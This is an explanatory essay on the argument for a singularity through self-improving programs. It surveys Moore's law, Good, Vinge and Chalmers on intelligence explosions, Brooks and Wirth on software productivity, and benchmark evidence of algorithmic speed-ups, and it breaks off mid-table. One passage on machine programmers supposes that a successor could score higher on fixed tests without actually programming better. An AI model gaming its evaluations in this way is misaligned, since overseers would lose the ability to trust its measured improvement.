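# Software progress, hardware progress and the case for a singularity through self-improving programs

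## The claim and the terms it uses

Computer scientists have said for decades that computers improve much faster than the programs that run on them. The computing power that chip makers offer for the same money compounds year after year, whereas people write programs by hand and don't get faster at that rate. A further claim is that if a program could do a programmer's job, software progress would no longer depend on human programmers. Programs would write better programs, which would write better ones still, and technology would change faster than people could follow. This outcome is usually called the technological singularity.

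The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of a singularity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which used long-run trends in technology to predict that it would happen in 2045. The idea of a machine that designs its own successor is more than forty years older than the book and does not depend on his dates.

### Hardware, software and Moore's law

Hardware is the physical machine, especially its processor and memory chips. Software is the programs, or instructions, that the machine carries out. A program implements an algorithm, a step-by-step method for getting from an input to a result. A programmer can often replace a slow algorithm with a fast one without changing the machine or what the user sees.

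The belief that hardware improves exponentially goes back to Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) worked out how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip's silicon and packaging over more parts, but it also makes the chip more likely to be faulty. The best number in 1965 was 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason why this would not continue for at least ten more years, so he expected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

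A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double, and small changes in it make a large difference over time. About 60 components fitted on a laboratory chip in 1965, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015). If that number doubles every year, it doubles ten times in a decade, which multiplies it by 1,024 and gives 61,440, close to Moore's figure. If it doubles every two years, it doubles five times in the same decade and reaches 1,920, a thirty-second as many.

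According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, Moore based his original forecast on five data points, and in 1975, with newer chips to go by, he slowed it to a doubling every two years. The physicist and chip designer Carver Mead named it "Moore's law", though it is not a law of nature. Engineers treated it as a schedule and worked to keep up with it, which helped make the prediction come true.

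Moore counted components, but a buyer cares more about hardware price-performance, the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The two are related. Moore expected the cost of making a component to fall to a tenth within five years, and cheaper components generally mean cheaper computation.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for a singularity through self-improving programs comes to this:

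1. Hardware improves exponentially.
2. Software improves more slowly, because people write it.
3. A program that programs as well as people do would remove that limit.
4. Such a program could write a better programming program, and each better one would speed up the making of the next.
5. So progress accelerates, towards a singularity.

The first two premises are about the historical record, and anyone can check them against measurements. The third and fourth are conditionals about a program that might not exist. The last step adds the much broader claim that faster progress in programming would lead to faster progress in everything else.

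Premise 2 also includes an explanation of why software is slow to improve, "because people write it", and much depends on that explanation. If the cause is that people type slowly, get tired and take twenty years to train, then a machine that does their work removes the limit. But software may be slow to improve because the problems are hard. For example, nobody knows quite what a hospital's record system should do until the nurses have tried a bad one. In that case a tireless machine programmer runs into the same difficulty, only sooner. People design chips too, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Moore's law has needed more and more labour to keep it going. If software and hardware progress both depend on human labour, it cannot be the whole difference between them.

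The conclusion does not need the first two premises, because a feedback loop could start even if software had always kept pace with chips. But if software does lag, and human labour is the cause, the lag is a reason to expect a large jump when machines take over that labour, since removing a tighter bottleneck allows a larger gain.

### Three things that people call software progress

People who confidently give opposite answers to the question "Does software lag behind hardware?" are often talking about different things.

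One is programmer productivity, or how much working software a person produces in a given time. If a developer who once needed three months to build a florist a website that takes orders can now do it in a week, productivity has gone up. The complaint that people write software by hand is about productivity.

Another is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a program needs for a fixed result. For example, a reader looking for a name in a printed phone book of a million names may have to check all million entries if they start on the first page and go in order. An equally fast reader who opens the book in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and does the same with what remains has to check at most 20.

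Software capability is what programs can do at all, regardless of how much computation they use. A phone can translate spoken Portuguese into spoken English, which no program on a home computer in 1990 could do, however long it ran.

Whether software lags behind hardware depends on whether software progress means programs that can do new things, programs that need less computation, or programs that take less time to develop. These can improve at different rates. A program can do something new but need an impractical amount of computation, and an excellent algorithm may take a mathematician ten years to find. The claim that software projects always run late is therefore compatible with the claim that a piece of mathematical software now solves the same problem with a thousandth of the computation.

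The distinction somewhat weakens the argument as it stands. Premise 2, read naturally, is about productivity. The loop in premise 4 also depends on efficiency and capability, because higher efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of a machine programmer, and higher capability makes each copy a better programmer. So slow productivity growth in the past is poor evidence about how the loop would behave, and fast efficiency growth does not show that programs are close to writing their own successors.

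### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The feedback idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people have built a good enough machine, they can set it to design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" follows. The most widely cited version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). That paper is mostly about how a brain-like machine might work, and Good expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument about what it would do next takes up only a few lines.

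Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

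Good shows that the machine can design better machines than people can, but a loop requires it to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies this missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that people designed the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine that people can design. If it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. Its successor is then a better designer than it was, and the same reasoning applies again. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

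Machines can become "ever more intelligent", however, without the total gain being large. If the first successor gains half a point on some scale of intelligence, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, every machine is more intelligent than the one before it, but the total gain never reaches one point. Chalmers therefore states the assumption of a large gain as a separate premise. He first claims that there will be machines of human-level intelligence, and then that machines above the human level will follow. His third claim, which he calls the amplification premise, is that those machines will lead to machines *far* above the human level, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is one thing that can be measured and compared across systems. He also allows for "defeaters", by which he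 means disasters, deliberate prevention, or a lack of interest in building the next machine.

Good's argument required a machine better than people at everything, whereas Premise 3 above requires only a program as good as people at programming. This weaker requirement may be why the idea has moved from philosophy into company plans. But a program that merely equals human programmers adds to the workforce, and may not be able to build something better than itself. The term "self-improving program" should therefore cover only a program that changes its own code, or builds its successor, *and is then better at doing so again*. The last clause excludes a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. Engineers can run an improved compiler on its own text and get a faster compiler, but the improvement stops there, because doing it a second time produces the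 same compiler.

### Vinge, and what "singularity" means

Good declined to say what the later machines would be like. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that difficulty the basis of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date on the steady improvement of hardware. He called the event a singularity because he thought people could not predict what would follow it. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, he argued, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that outdid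 people by a similar margin would bring a change as deep as the arrival of humans, and people could not forecast the result any more than animals could have forecast cities.

Vinge expected devising the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so a machine as intelligent as a person would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The program would then start on machines with power to spare, which is one reason to expect a sudden change. But Vinge also described how the runaway might never happen. If the brain computes far more than most researchers supposed, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it. People would then have very powerful machines that they could not improve further. Chalmers also thought the history of AI suggested that software was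 the main bottleneck, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends. The software lag in premise 2 can therefore support either side, since a self-improving program would remove it, but the lag is also a reason to doubt that such a program will arrive on schedule.

By now "singularity" has at least three meanings, and a good deal of quarrelling comes from sliding between them.

| Meaning | What happens | What would count against it |
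|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, again and again, until they far surpass people | The gains shrink and the series levels off |
| Vinge's limit on prediction | Change goes so far that earlier models of the world no longer work | People forecast the later course of events reasonably well |
| Mathematical singularity | Some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date | Any limit that keeps the quantity finite |

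Kurzweil uses the term for change so fast that unaided people cannot follow it, which is closest to Vinge's usage. An older and looser remark comes from a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. The usage of "intelligence explosion" has also changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. This describes the pace of progress, and it could happen without any machine that meets Good's definition.

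In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches one, since a chip whose component count doubles every year has a finite count on every date. For a quantity to become infinite on a particular date, the doublings must speed up, and Chalmers repeats a well-known account of how they might. Suppose that computer designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, then three, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

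Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically separate from Good's intelligence explosion. The machines in it get faster but not cleverer. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Chalmers notes that physics rules it out, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in it. Ord found that even Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely, because a finite world has no room for infinite knowledge. Serious defenders of the recipe claim that growth might follow such a curve for a while, and get very far, before something stops it.

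### Why a software loop could turn faster

Engineers have long used computers to design chips, which make better computers, which help design the next chips. This feedback loop has not produced a singularity, so anyone who expects one from self-improving software needs to explain why that loop would be different.

Part of the answer is how much of the work machines do, since people have done most of the work in chip design. The rest is how long each round of improvement takes. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguish hardware advances, which improve the quality and quantity of computing equipment, from software advances, which improve the data, algorithms, code and working methods of AI research. A developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, but a better chip design has to be manufactured, often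 in a factory that has yet to be built, and that typically takes years.

Ord calls the time for one turn of a feedback loop its generation time. His example is the howl of a microphone too near its loudspeaker. If the microphone is 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come round again, so the volume rises in steps, one every tenth of a second. Machines that improve machines also form a loop with a generation time. Suppose, for illustration, that each turn makes the system 20 per cent better, and that a turn takes three years for hardware and three months for software. After three years, the hardware loop has turned once, for a gain of 20 per cent. The software loop has turned twelve times, and because the gains compound, the system is almost nine times as good.

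"Almost immediately" is a better description of putting a finished program to work than of making one. Copying an ordinary program takes seconds, but a leading AI system acquires its abilities in a training run, a long computation on a great many chips. Chan and colleagues put the length of such runs at three months or more. Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving an existing system after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training, but it is unclear how much either will help. The software loop is also limited to the chips that already exist, including for the experiments that tell researchers whether a new idea works. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can shorten the generation time without limit. He shows that unless this happens there is no mathematical singularity, however large the improvement in each generation. Capabilities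 could still rise very fast if the gains per generation are sustained.

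## Why software engineers said software falls behind

Premise 2, that software improves more slowly than hardware because people write it, started as a complaint among software engineers. They argued mostly from projects that had gone badly, and occasionally from numbers.

### The software crisis

In October 1968, NATO's science committee brought more than fifty people from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany, to discuss the trouble with large programs. The organizers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, since it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline that other engineers had. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) reproduces much of the discussion in the speakers' own words.

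Everybody was thinking of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new line of computers. Edward David, one of the participants, cited the head of IBM as saying that it had cost over 50 million dollars a year and taken at least 5,000 person-years of work. David also said that estimates of the labour tended to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4 when a program involved new ideas, but were often within 10 to 30 per cent of the actual amount when it resembled earlier programs.

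*Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) begins with the usual account, in which the conference participants agreed that a "software crisis" was raging. The printed discussion shows less agreement. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and said that only large systems were in difficulty, while payroll and sorting programs were fine. Buxton thought it obvious that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well. Ross answered that healthy arms and legs don't help a man who is having a heart attack. Naur and Randell warned that the conference had concentrated on problems and tended to understate the field's achievements. Hellige (2006) goes further and calls the description of the crisis "greatly exaggerated", because the organizers were also offering the cure.

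In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the software crisis on better hardware. Early machines were so small and slow that programmers put much of their effort into squeezing programs into them, and many people expected programming to become easy once machines were powerful enough. Machines then became more than a thousand times as powerful, but programming became harder. People's ambitions had grown in proportion to the machines, so programmers now had to write programs that nobody would have dared attempt a few years before.

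Software can fall further behind in Dijkstra's sense even while programmers improve quickly, because he compared what they could write with what the machines could run if somebody wrote it. Fraser had said much the same at Garmisch, where he thought the industry was making great progress but demands were growing faster. A gap like this doesn't measure the rate of software progress, because it also depends on how much people want software to do.

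Dijkstra forecast that before the end of the 1970s programmers would need only a few per cent of the labour to build the systems they were then struggling with, and that those systems would have almost no bugs. They would do this by keeping programs simple enough to understand and by developing a proof of correctness alongside each one. Large programs did not become nearly free of bugs. More than twenty years later, Scientific American (1994) described about three quarters of large systems as "operating failures". That label covers systems that nobody used as well as those that did not work as intended, so the figure depends a good deal on what the buyers had intended.

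### Essential and accidental work

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, made the most careful argument that programmer productivity would continue to lag. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which come from what the programmer is trying to build. In a payroll program, working out what to pay an employee who changes jobs in the middle of the month is an essential difficulty. Deciding which memory cell would hold the salary, as a programmer might have had to do in 1955, is an accidental one.

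Brooks thought the great past advances had all removed accidental work. High-level languages let a programmer write in something closer to algebra or English than to the processor's own instructions, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, so a programmer got results back while still remembering the problem. But the gains from each advance are limited. Once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, for example, people can't notice further improvement.

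The time a task takes is the sum of the times for its parts, which limits how much any tool can help. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental and a tool removes all of it, a fraction 1 − *a* remains, so productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*).

| Accidental share of the work | Gain if a tool removes it all | Gain if a tool makes it ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 1.8 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 3.1 |
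| Nine tenths | 10 | 5.3 |

Eliminating accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if it made up at least nine tenths of the total, and Brooks doubted that it still did. He forecast that no single development, in technology or in management, would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, though he thought many innovations together should bring one.

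The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the share of time that goes to conceptual work, which Brooks did not measure. He says only that he *believes* it is most of the time. The formula also treats accidental and essential work as independent, and they may not be. Brooks recommended rapid prototyping, in which programmers build a rough version early so that clients can try it, to help with the essential work of finding out what clients want. A tool that cuts the time to write a prototype from a month to a day removes accidental work, but it also lets clients try many more versions, which speeds up the essential work in a way the formula leaves out.

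Brooks also thought that the unusual thing was how fast hardware had improved, not how slowly software had. Hardware price-performance had improved a millionfold in thirty years, doubling about every year and a half, and he knew of no other technology in history that had done this. If he was right, software lags behind chips just as cars and houses do, and its slowness needs no special explanation. This weakens the claim in premise 2 that software lags because people write it.

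### How the forecast has fared

Brooks's decade ended in 1996. One prominent dissenter was the programmer Brad Cox, who scanned Brooks's paper and added a note at its head. Cox wrote several articles and a book and founded a company, all based on his disagreement with the paper's main conclusion. Shapiro (1997), in *Splitting the Difference*, was closer to Brooks's view. He examined 25 years of professional and trade journals and found that software technologists had often searched for a single best solution, although the nature of software made one very unlikely.

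These judgements come from experience and the literature. A proper test would compare similar teams writing similar programs in 1986 and 1996, but it would be hard to arrange because companies rarely pay to have the same program written twice.

The forecast also depends on what counts as output. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell (2018) looked back at the Garmisch meeting and distinguished packaged software, which many customers buy off the shelf, from large systems made for one customer. The package industry did not exist in 1968 and has since been very successful, but some large one-off projects still have problems much like those of 1968.

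Brooks had anticipated this. He observed that if *n* customers use copies of a program, its developers' productivity is in effect multiplied by *n*, and he called the mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering. He attributed the trend to cheaper hardware. Someone who bought a computer for 2 million dollars in 1960 could afford another 250,000 dollars for a custom payroll program, but someone who bought a 50,000-dollar machine in the 1980s could not, and changed the payroll procedures to fit a package. His forecast looks sound if productivity means new programs written per programmer, but if it means working software in the hands of users, packages have raised it far more than tenfold, since ten customers are enough for a tenfold gain.

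### What slows programmers down

A chip maker who learns to make smaller transistors can apply the improvement to every transistor on the chip. Programmers have no physical quantity that they can shrink to make a whole program better. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth argued that hardware had become cheap mainly through better ways of duplicating designs and much less through better ways of designing. Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, so nearly all of its cost is design.

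Free copying also means that people mostly ask programmers for something that doesn't exist yet, because they can copy an existing program if it does the job. Kinslow told the Garmisch meeting that in 18 years in the business he had never done the same thing twice, and that he would like to. David's estimates for new work of this kind were out by a factor of 2.5 to 4.

Brooks argued that a program's complexity grows faster than its size because a larger program has more *different* parts, and those parts interact. The parts differ because programmers turn any two similar parts into one. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs to check for interactions, and a hundred parts have 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

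Programmers can avoid many of these interactions. If they sort the hundred parts into ten modules of ten, and each module deals with the others only as a whole, there are 45 possible pairs inside each module and 45 between modules, or 495 in all, a tenth as many as before. Dijkstra relied on this kind of abstraction when he argued that the effort of writing a program need not grow with the square of its length. Nobody had proved such a law, he said, and with good enough abstractions effort need only grow in proportion to length. But designers have to find the right modules, which Wirth considered the most demanding part of system design, and they rarely do so at the first attempt.

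Some of the few hard numbers in this literature concern size. Harr, who worked on the programs for an electronic telephone exchange, presented figures for four jobs at the Garmisch meeting.

| Job | Programmers | Person-years | Words of program per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the exchange | 83 | 101 | 515 |
| Maintaining the exchange | 60 | 81 | 630 |
| Compiler | 9 | 17 | 2,230 |
| Translation data assembler | 13 | 11 | 2,270 |

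People on the two big jobs each produced about a quarter as much as people on the small ones. Team size could explain the gap, but so could the type of work. The small teams wrote programming tools, whereas the large ones wrote software for an exchange that was allowed two hours out of service in 40 years. The table also covers only one project at one time. Premise 2 is about how fast productivity changes, so testing it would require repeating the measurement over many years.

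Old software slows programmers down too. A new program has to work with existing systems, file formats and office rules. Brooks pointed out that much of this complexity is arbitrary, because different people designed each piece and had no reason to make the pieces agree. Successful programs also outlive the machines they were written for, and their users keep asking for more. Replacing or even changing these programs is risky. At Garmisch, d'Agapeyeff put the cost of testing a change to a large on-line system at almost 100 times the cost of making it. Old languages persist as well. Dijkstra wanted programmers to forget Fortran, an early high-level language, and blamed the need for compatibility for tying them to it.

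Brooks thought the hardest part of building software is deciding what to build. Clients don't know what they want and usually haven't thought about the problem in the detail a program requires. Even a client who asks for a copy of the old paper system never wants exactly that. Brooks thought it impossible for clients to specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He offers no measurements for this, but it fits David's figures, since people who don't yet know what they are building can hardly estimate how long it will take.

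### Cheap hardware and Wirth's law

While Brooks complained about productivity, Wirth thought software was becoming less efficient. He wrote that a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970, but that by 1995 editors for programmers needed a hundred times as much to do essentially the same job. He quoted a saying he credited to his colleague Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." People now call it Wirth's law.

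Wirth offered Reiser's saying with a touch of humour, and said that nobody can prove or refute a law stated in such general terms. His evidence doesn't establish it. By his figures, Intel's main family of processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993. For the saying to be literally true of programs on those processors, an ordinary task would have to have taken more than 335 times as much computation by the end. Wirth gives programs' sizes in memory but not their running times, and a program can become much larger without becoming slower in proportion.

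Wirth is more convincing on why programs grow. When memory and fast processors are cheap, nobody has to keep programs small and efficient. Vendors add almost any feature that customers ask for, every customer gets all of them, and the first product on the market usually beats a better one that arrives later. To show that programs needn't be so large, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built Oberon, a complete system with its own programming language, between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including the editor and compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes.

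Oberon's basic system worked with text alone. Wirth regarded pictures and icons as inessential, but many buyers evidently disagreed. In *Why software jewels are rare*, a reply to Wirth, David Parnas argued that designers in a competitive market must add capabilities they would otherwise leave out. Bert Hubert renewed Wirth's complaint in *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), citing 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that bring in 1,600 other pieces of software of unknown origin. He also raises a security problem that Wirth had not stressed. His examples show how bad things can get, but not how common such programs are.

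Some of this waste is a sensible trade. A programmer who can use ten times the memory may finish in a week what would otherwise take two months, and when memory is cheap the customer gains. Brooks approved of the trade and thought operating systems were an excellent use of cheap hardware, though people in the 1960s had condemned them for using too much memory and processor time. To that extent, programmers are giving up efficiency to gain productivity, and Wirth's complaint should not be added to Brooks's as if they were two separate lags. Wirth would probably not accept this, because Oberon was both small and quick to build. His complaint is also about everyday products, and the average program can become less efficient even while the best known algorithm for a problem improves.

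### What would still slow a machine programmer

Brooks's limit applies to tools that leave the thinking to people. A program that did a programmer's whole job would do the essential work as well, so the formula would not limit the gain. In 1986 Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence, because the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He also doubted that computers could generate programs from a statement of the problem, except in narrow fields such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts already have rules for choosing a method. He could hardly imagine how to extend this to ordinary software. That doubt has not held up well, since AI systems now write many kinds of program from a description in English, but his remark about deciding what to say has held up better.

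Some of the difficulties Brooks called essential come from human minds as much as from software. He complained that software is invisible, because no single diagram can capture it the way a floor plan captures a building. That handicaps designers who think in pictures, but a machine might not need pictures. He also called staff turnover a disaster because each newcomer has so much to learn, whereas a machine programmer that knows a system could be copied. A machine would still have to handle the interactions between parts and find good modules, but if it could keep more of the program in view, it might manage larger programs before losing track of them.

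A machine would also have to work with the old systems and their arbitrary rules. It could read the documentation faster than a person can, but it could not change a tax form or another company's file format, and it would still have to test its changes before installing them on a working telephone exchange.

Requirements are the hardest obstacle to remove, because only the clients can judge whether a program suits them, and they have to use it to find out. The arithmetic in "No Silver Bullet" also applies when a project is divided into the clients' time and everything else. If clients spend a fifth of a project's calendar time trying versions and making up their minds, a machine that did everything else instantly would finish the project at most five times as fast.

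A program that improves programs may avoid much of the requirements problem. Someone improving a machine programmer can specify much of the goal in advance, such as passing more of a fixed set of tests or using less computation. This makes the task more like Brooks's sorting programs than his payroll. The problem remains if the tests are a poor measure of programming ability, because a successor could then score higher without programming any better, and someone would have to notice that it had not improved.

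## Hardware and algorithms compared on standard computing problems

Brooks and Wirth had few measurements, partly because nobody can rerun the software projects of 1970. Algorithmic efficiency is much easier to measure. Many old programs survive, so an engineer can time one on a modern computer and compare it with a current program for the same problem.

### Separating the two factors

Suppose an old program takes 1,000 seconds on an old machine, and a new program takes 5 seconds on a new machine. The total gain is a factor of 200, but these two timings aren't enough to separate the hardware's contribution from the software's. That requires also running the old program on the new machine. If that takes 100 seconds, the new machine accounts for a factor of 10 (from 1,000 seconds to 100), and the new program accounts for the remaining factor of 20 (from 100 seconds to 5).

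This split holds only if the new program would also have been 20 times as fast as the old one on the old machine. It might not fit into the old machine's memory, or it might rely on features that old chips lack. In that case, the size of each factor depends on which upgrade is counted first. Engineers seldom test the new program on the old machine because they would need a working computer from decades ago.

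### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The most famous comparison comes from linear programming, which finds the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits, when costs and limits are all simple sums. An early problem was to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of nine nutrients. Solving it for 77 foods in 1947 took 120 person-days on desk calculators, according to Grötschel's *Solving Linear Programs* (2013).

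The German mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and programs of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold speedup, processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. White House science advisers quoted these numbers in 2010, and others repeated them second-hand, including The Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

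The fifteenth root of each factor gives the yearly improvement, which is about 1.6 times for processors (1,000^(1/15)) and about 2.0 times for algorithms (43,000^(1/15)). On this one problem, algorithms doubled in speed about every year and processors about every year and a half.

The original timings come from Robert Bixby, who founded CPLEX and Gurobi, two companies that make solvers (programs for such problems). *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2015) describes a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby ran three releases of the CPLEX solver on the same type of machine, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4.

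| Release | Time to solve | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The factor for algorithms is therefore a measurement. The figure of 82 years seems to have been calculated, because 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is about 82 years. Probably nobody ran the model on a computer from 1988, which probably wouldn't have had enough memory for it. The factor of 1,000 for processors seems to be a general estimate of how much faster they had become.

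The model was also unusually favourable to algorithms. In Bixby's overall figures for linear programs between 1988 and 2004, which Grötschel reproduces, algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600. Algorithms therefore improved only slightly faster, by 66 per cent a year compared with 59 per cent for machines.

"Algorithms" is a loose word here, too. Bixby's example uses the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. It moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed plans, improving the plan as it goes. Most of the 43,500-fold gain therefore seems to have come from better implementation of an old method. New methods contributed to the overall factor of 3,300, which compares the primal simplex algorithm with the best of three methods.

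Bixby sold solvers, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the head of Gurobi both designed and analysed a benchmark of this kind and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. The paper also points out that the benchmark understates progress in one way. When a slow solver reaches the time limit, the limit counts as its time, which makes old solvers look better than they were.

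### Solvers since 2001

Many plans require whole numbers. An airline can't assign 0.4 of an aeroplane to a route, for example. Problems with this requirement are called mixed-integer programs, and they are much harder to solve than problems without it. A solver usually starts by ignoring the requirement. If the answer contains a fraction, the solver splits the problem into cases, such as no aeroplane or at least one, and solves each of them. It drops any case that can't beat the best whole-number plan found so far.

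Bixby tested CPLEX on 1,852 real problems of this kind and found that the 2007 release was 29,530 times as fast as the 1991 release on the same hardware. He attributes part of the gain to work in 1998, when programmers went through a "theoretical backlog" of techniques, some of which mathematicians had published decades before. In a 2017 version of his talk, he put the total gain since 1991 at a factor of more than 1.3 million. He estimated that a current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times as fast as a 1991 solver on a current machine.

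Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found much smaller gains. For each problem, they compared the best time from any of three solvers from 2000 to 2003 with the best time from the leading solvers of 2019 and 2020. To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran a routine that had not changed between releases on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. Over 16 problems, the modern machine was about 20 times as fast. The solvers themselves had become about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones.

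Gains on individual problems vary widely around these averages. In a sample of nine mixed-integer problems that Koch and colleagues list, the combined speedup from hardware and software ranges from a factor of 33 to a factor of 43,725. On the problem that gained most, the old solver worked through 28,354 cases in more than 32 hours, while the new one needed a single case and less than three seconds.

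Part of the disagreement with Bixby comes from the choice of problems. A speed-up is a ratio of two times, so Koch and colleagues could calculate one only for problems that the old solvers finished within a limit of about a day. Of the 240 mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could solve, the old ones did not solve 156, or 65 per cent, in time. Koch and colleagues therefore say that their averages considerably understate progress in algorithms. It is hard to establish by how much, because the old programs would have to run for years.

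Recent work has not settled the matter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. It takes that range from Koch and colleagues and a 2025 paper, and adds no new timings.

### New solvers on a 1999 computer

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested new programs for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, on an old machine. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. For example, the formula could represent the constraints on a dinner party: Anna won't sit next to Ben, and Ben will come only if Clara does.

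The comparison used a Pentium III from 1999 that could still run a modern operating system and a server bought in 2019. Old and new solvers were given the same 200 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds per formula. The table shows how many formulas each solver finished.

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
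| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. But both groups reached 124 when counting every formula that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That conclusion is fair for these solvers and formulas, but they warn that other choices might give a different result.

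The table also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. On average, the new machine let the old solvers solve 27 more formulas and the new solvers 97 more. Some of that difference may reflect how many formulas each solver had narrowly failed to solve on the old machine. But Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress, while MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, did worse on the old machine than the best old solver did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's programmers had tuned it to modern chips. If so, some of its software progress was progress in using hardware that didn't exist in 1999.

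### Most algorithms are not solvers

Companies pay a lot for better solvers, so solvers may have improved more than other programs. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family gives exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list.

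They compared how the number of steps grows with *n*, the size of the input, rather than timing programs, because the same discovery reduces the number of steps by a larger factor on a larger problem. An algorithm that compares every item in a list with every other takes about *n*² steps, and a better one might take about *n* log₂ *n*. For a thousand items, the better algorithm takes about 10,000 steps instead of a million, a 100-fold reduction. For a million items, the reduction is about 50,000-fold.

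Sherry and Thompson then calculated an average yearly improvement for 110 of the families and compared it with processors' scores on a standard test between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size (*n*) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
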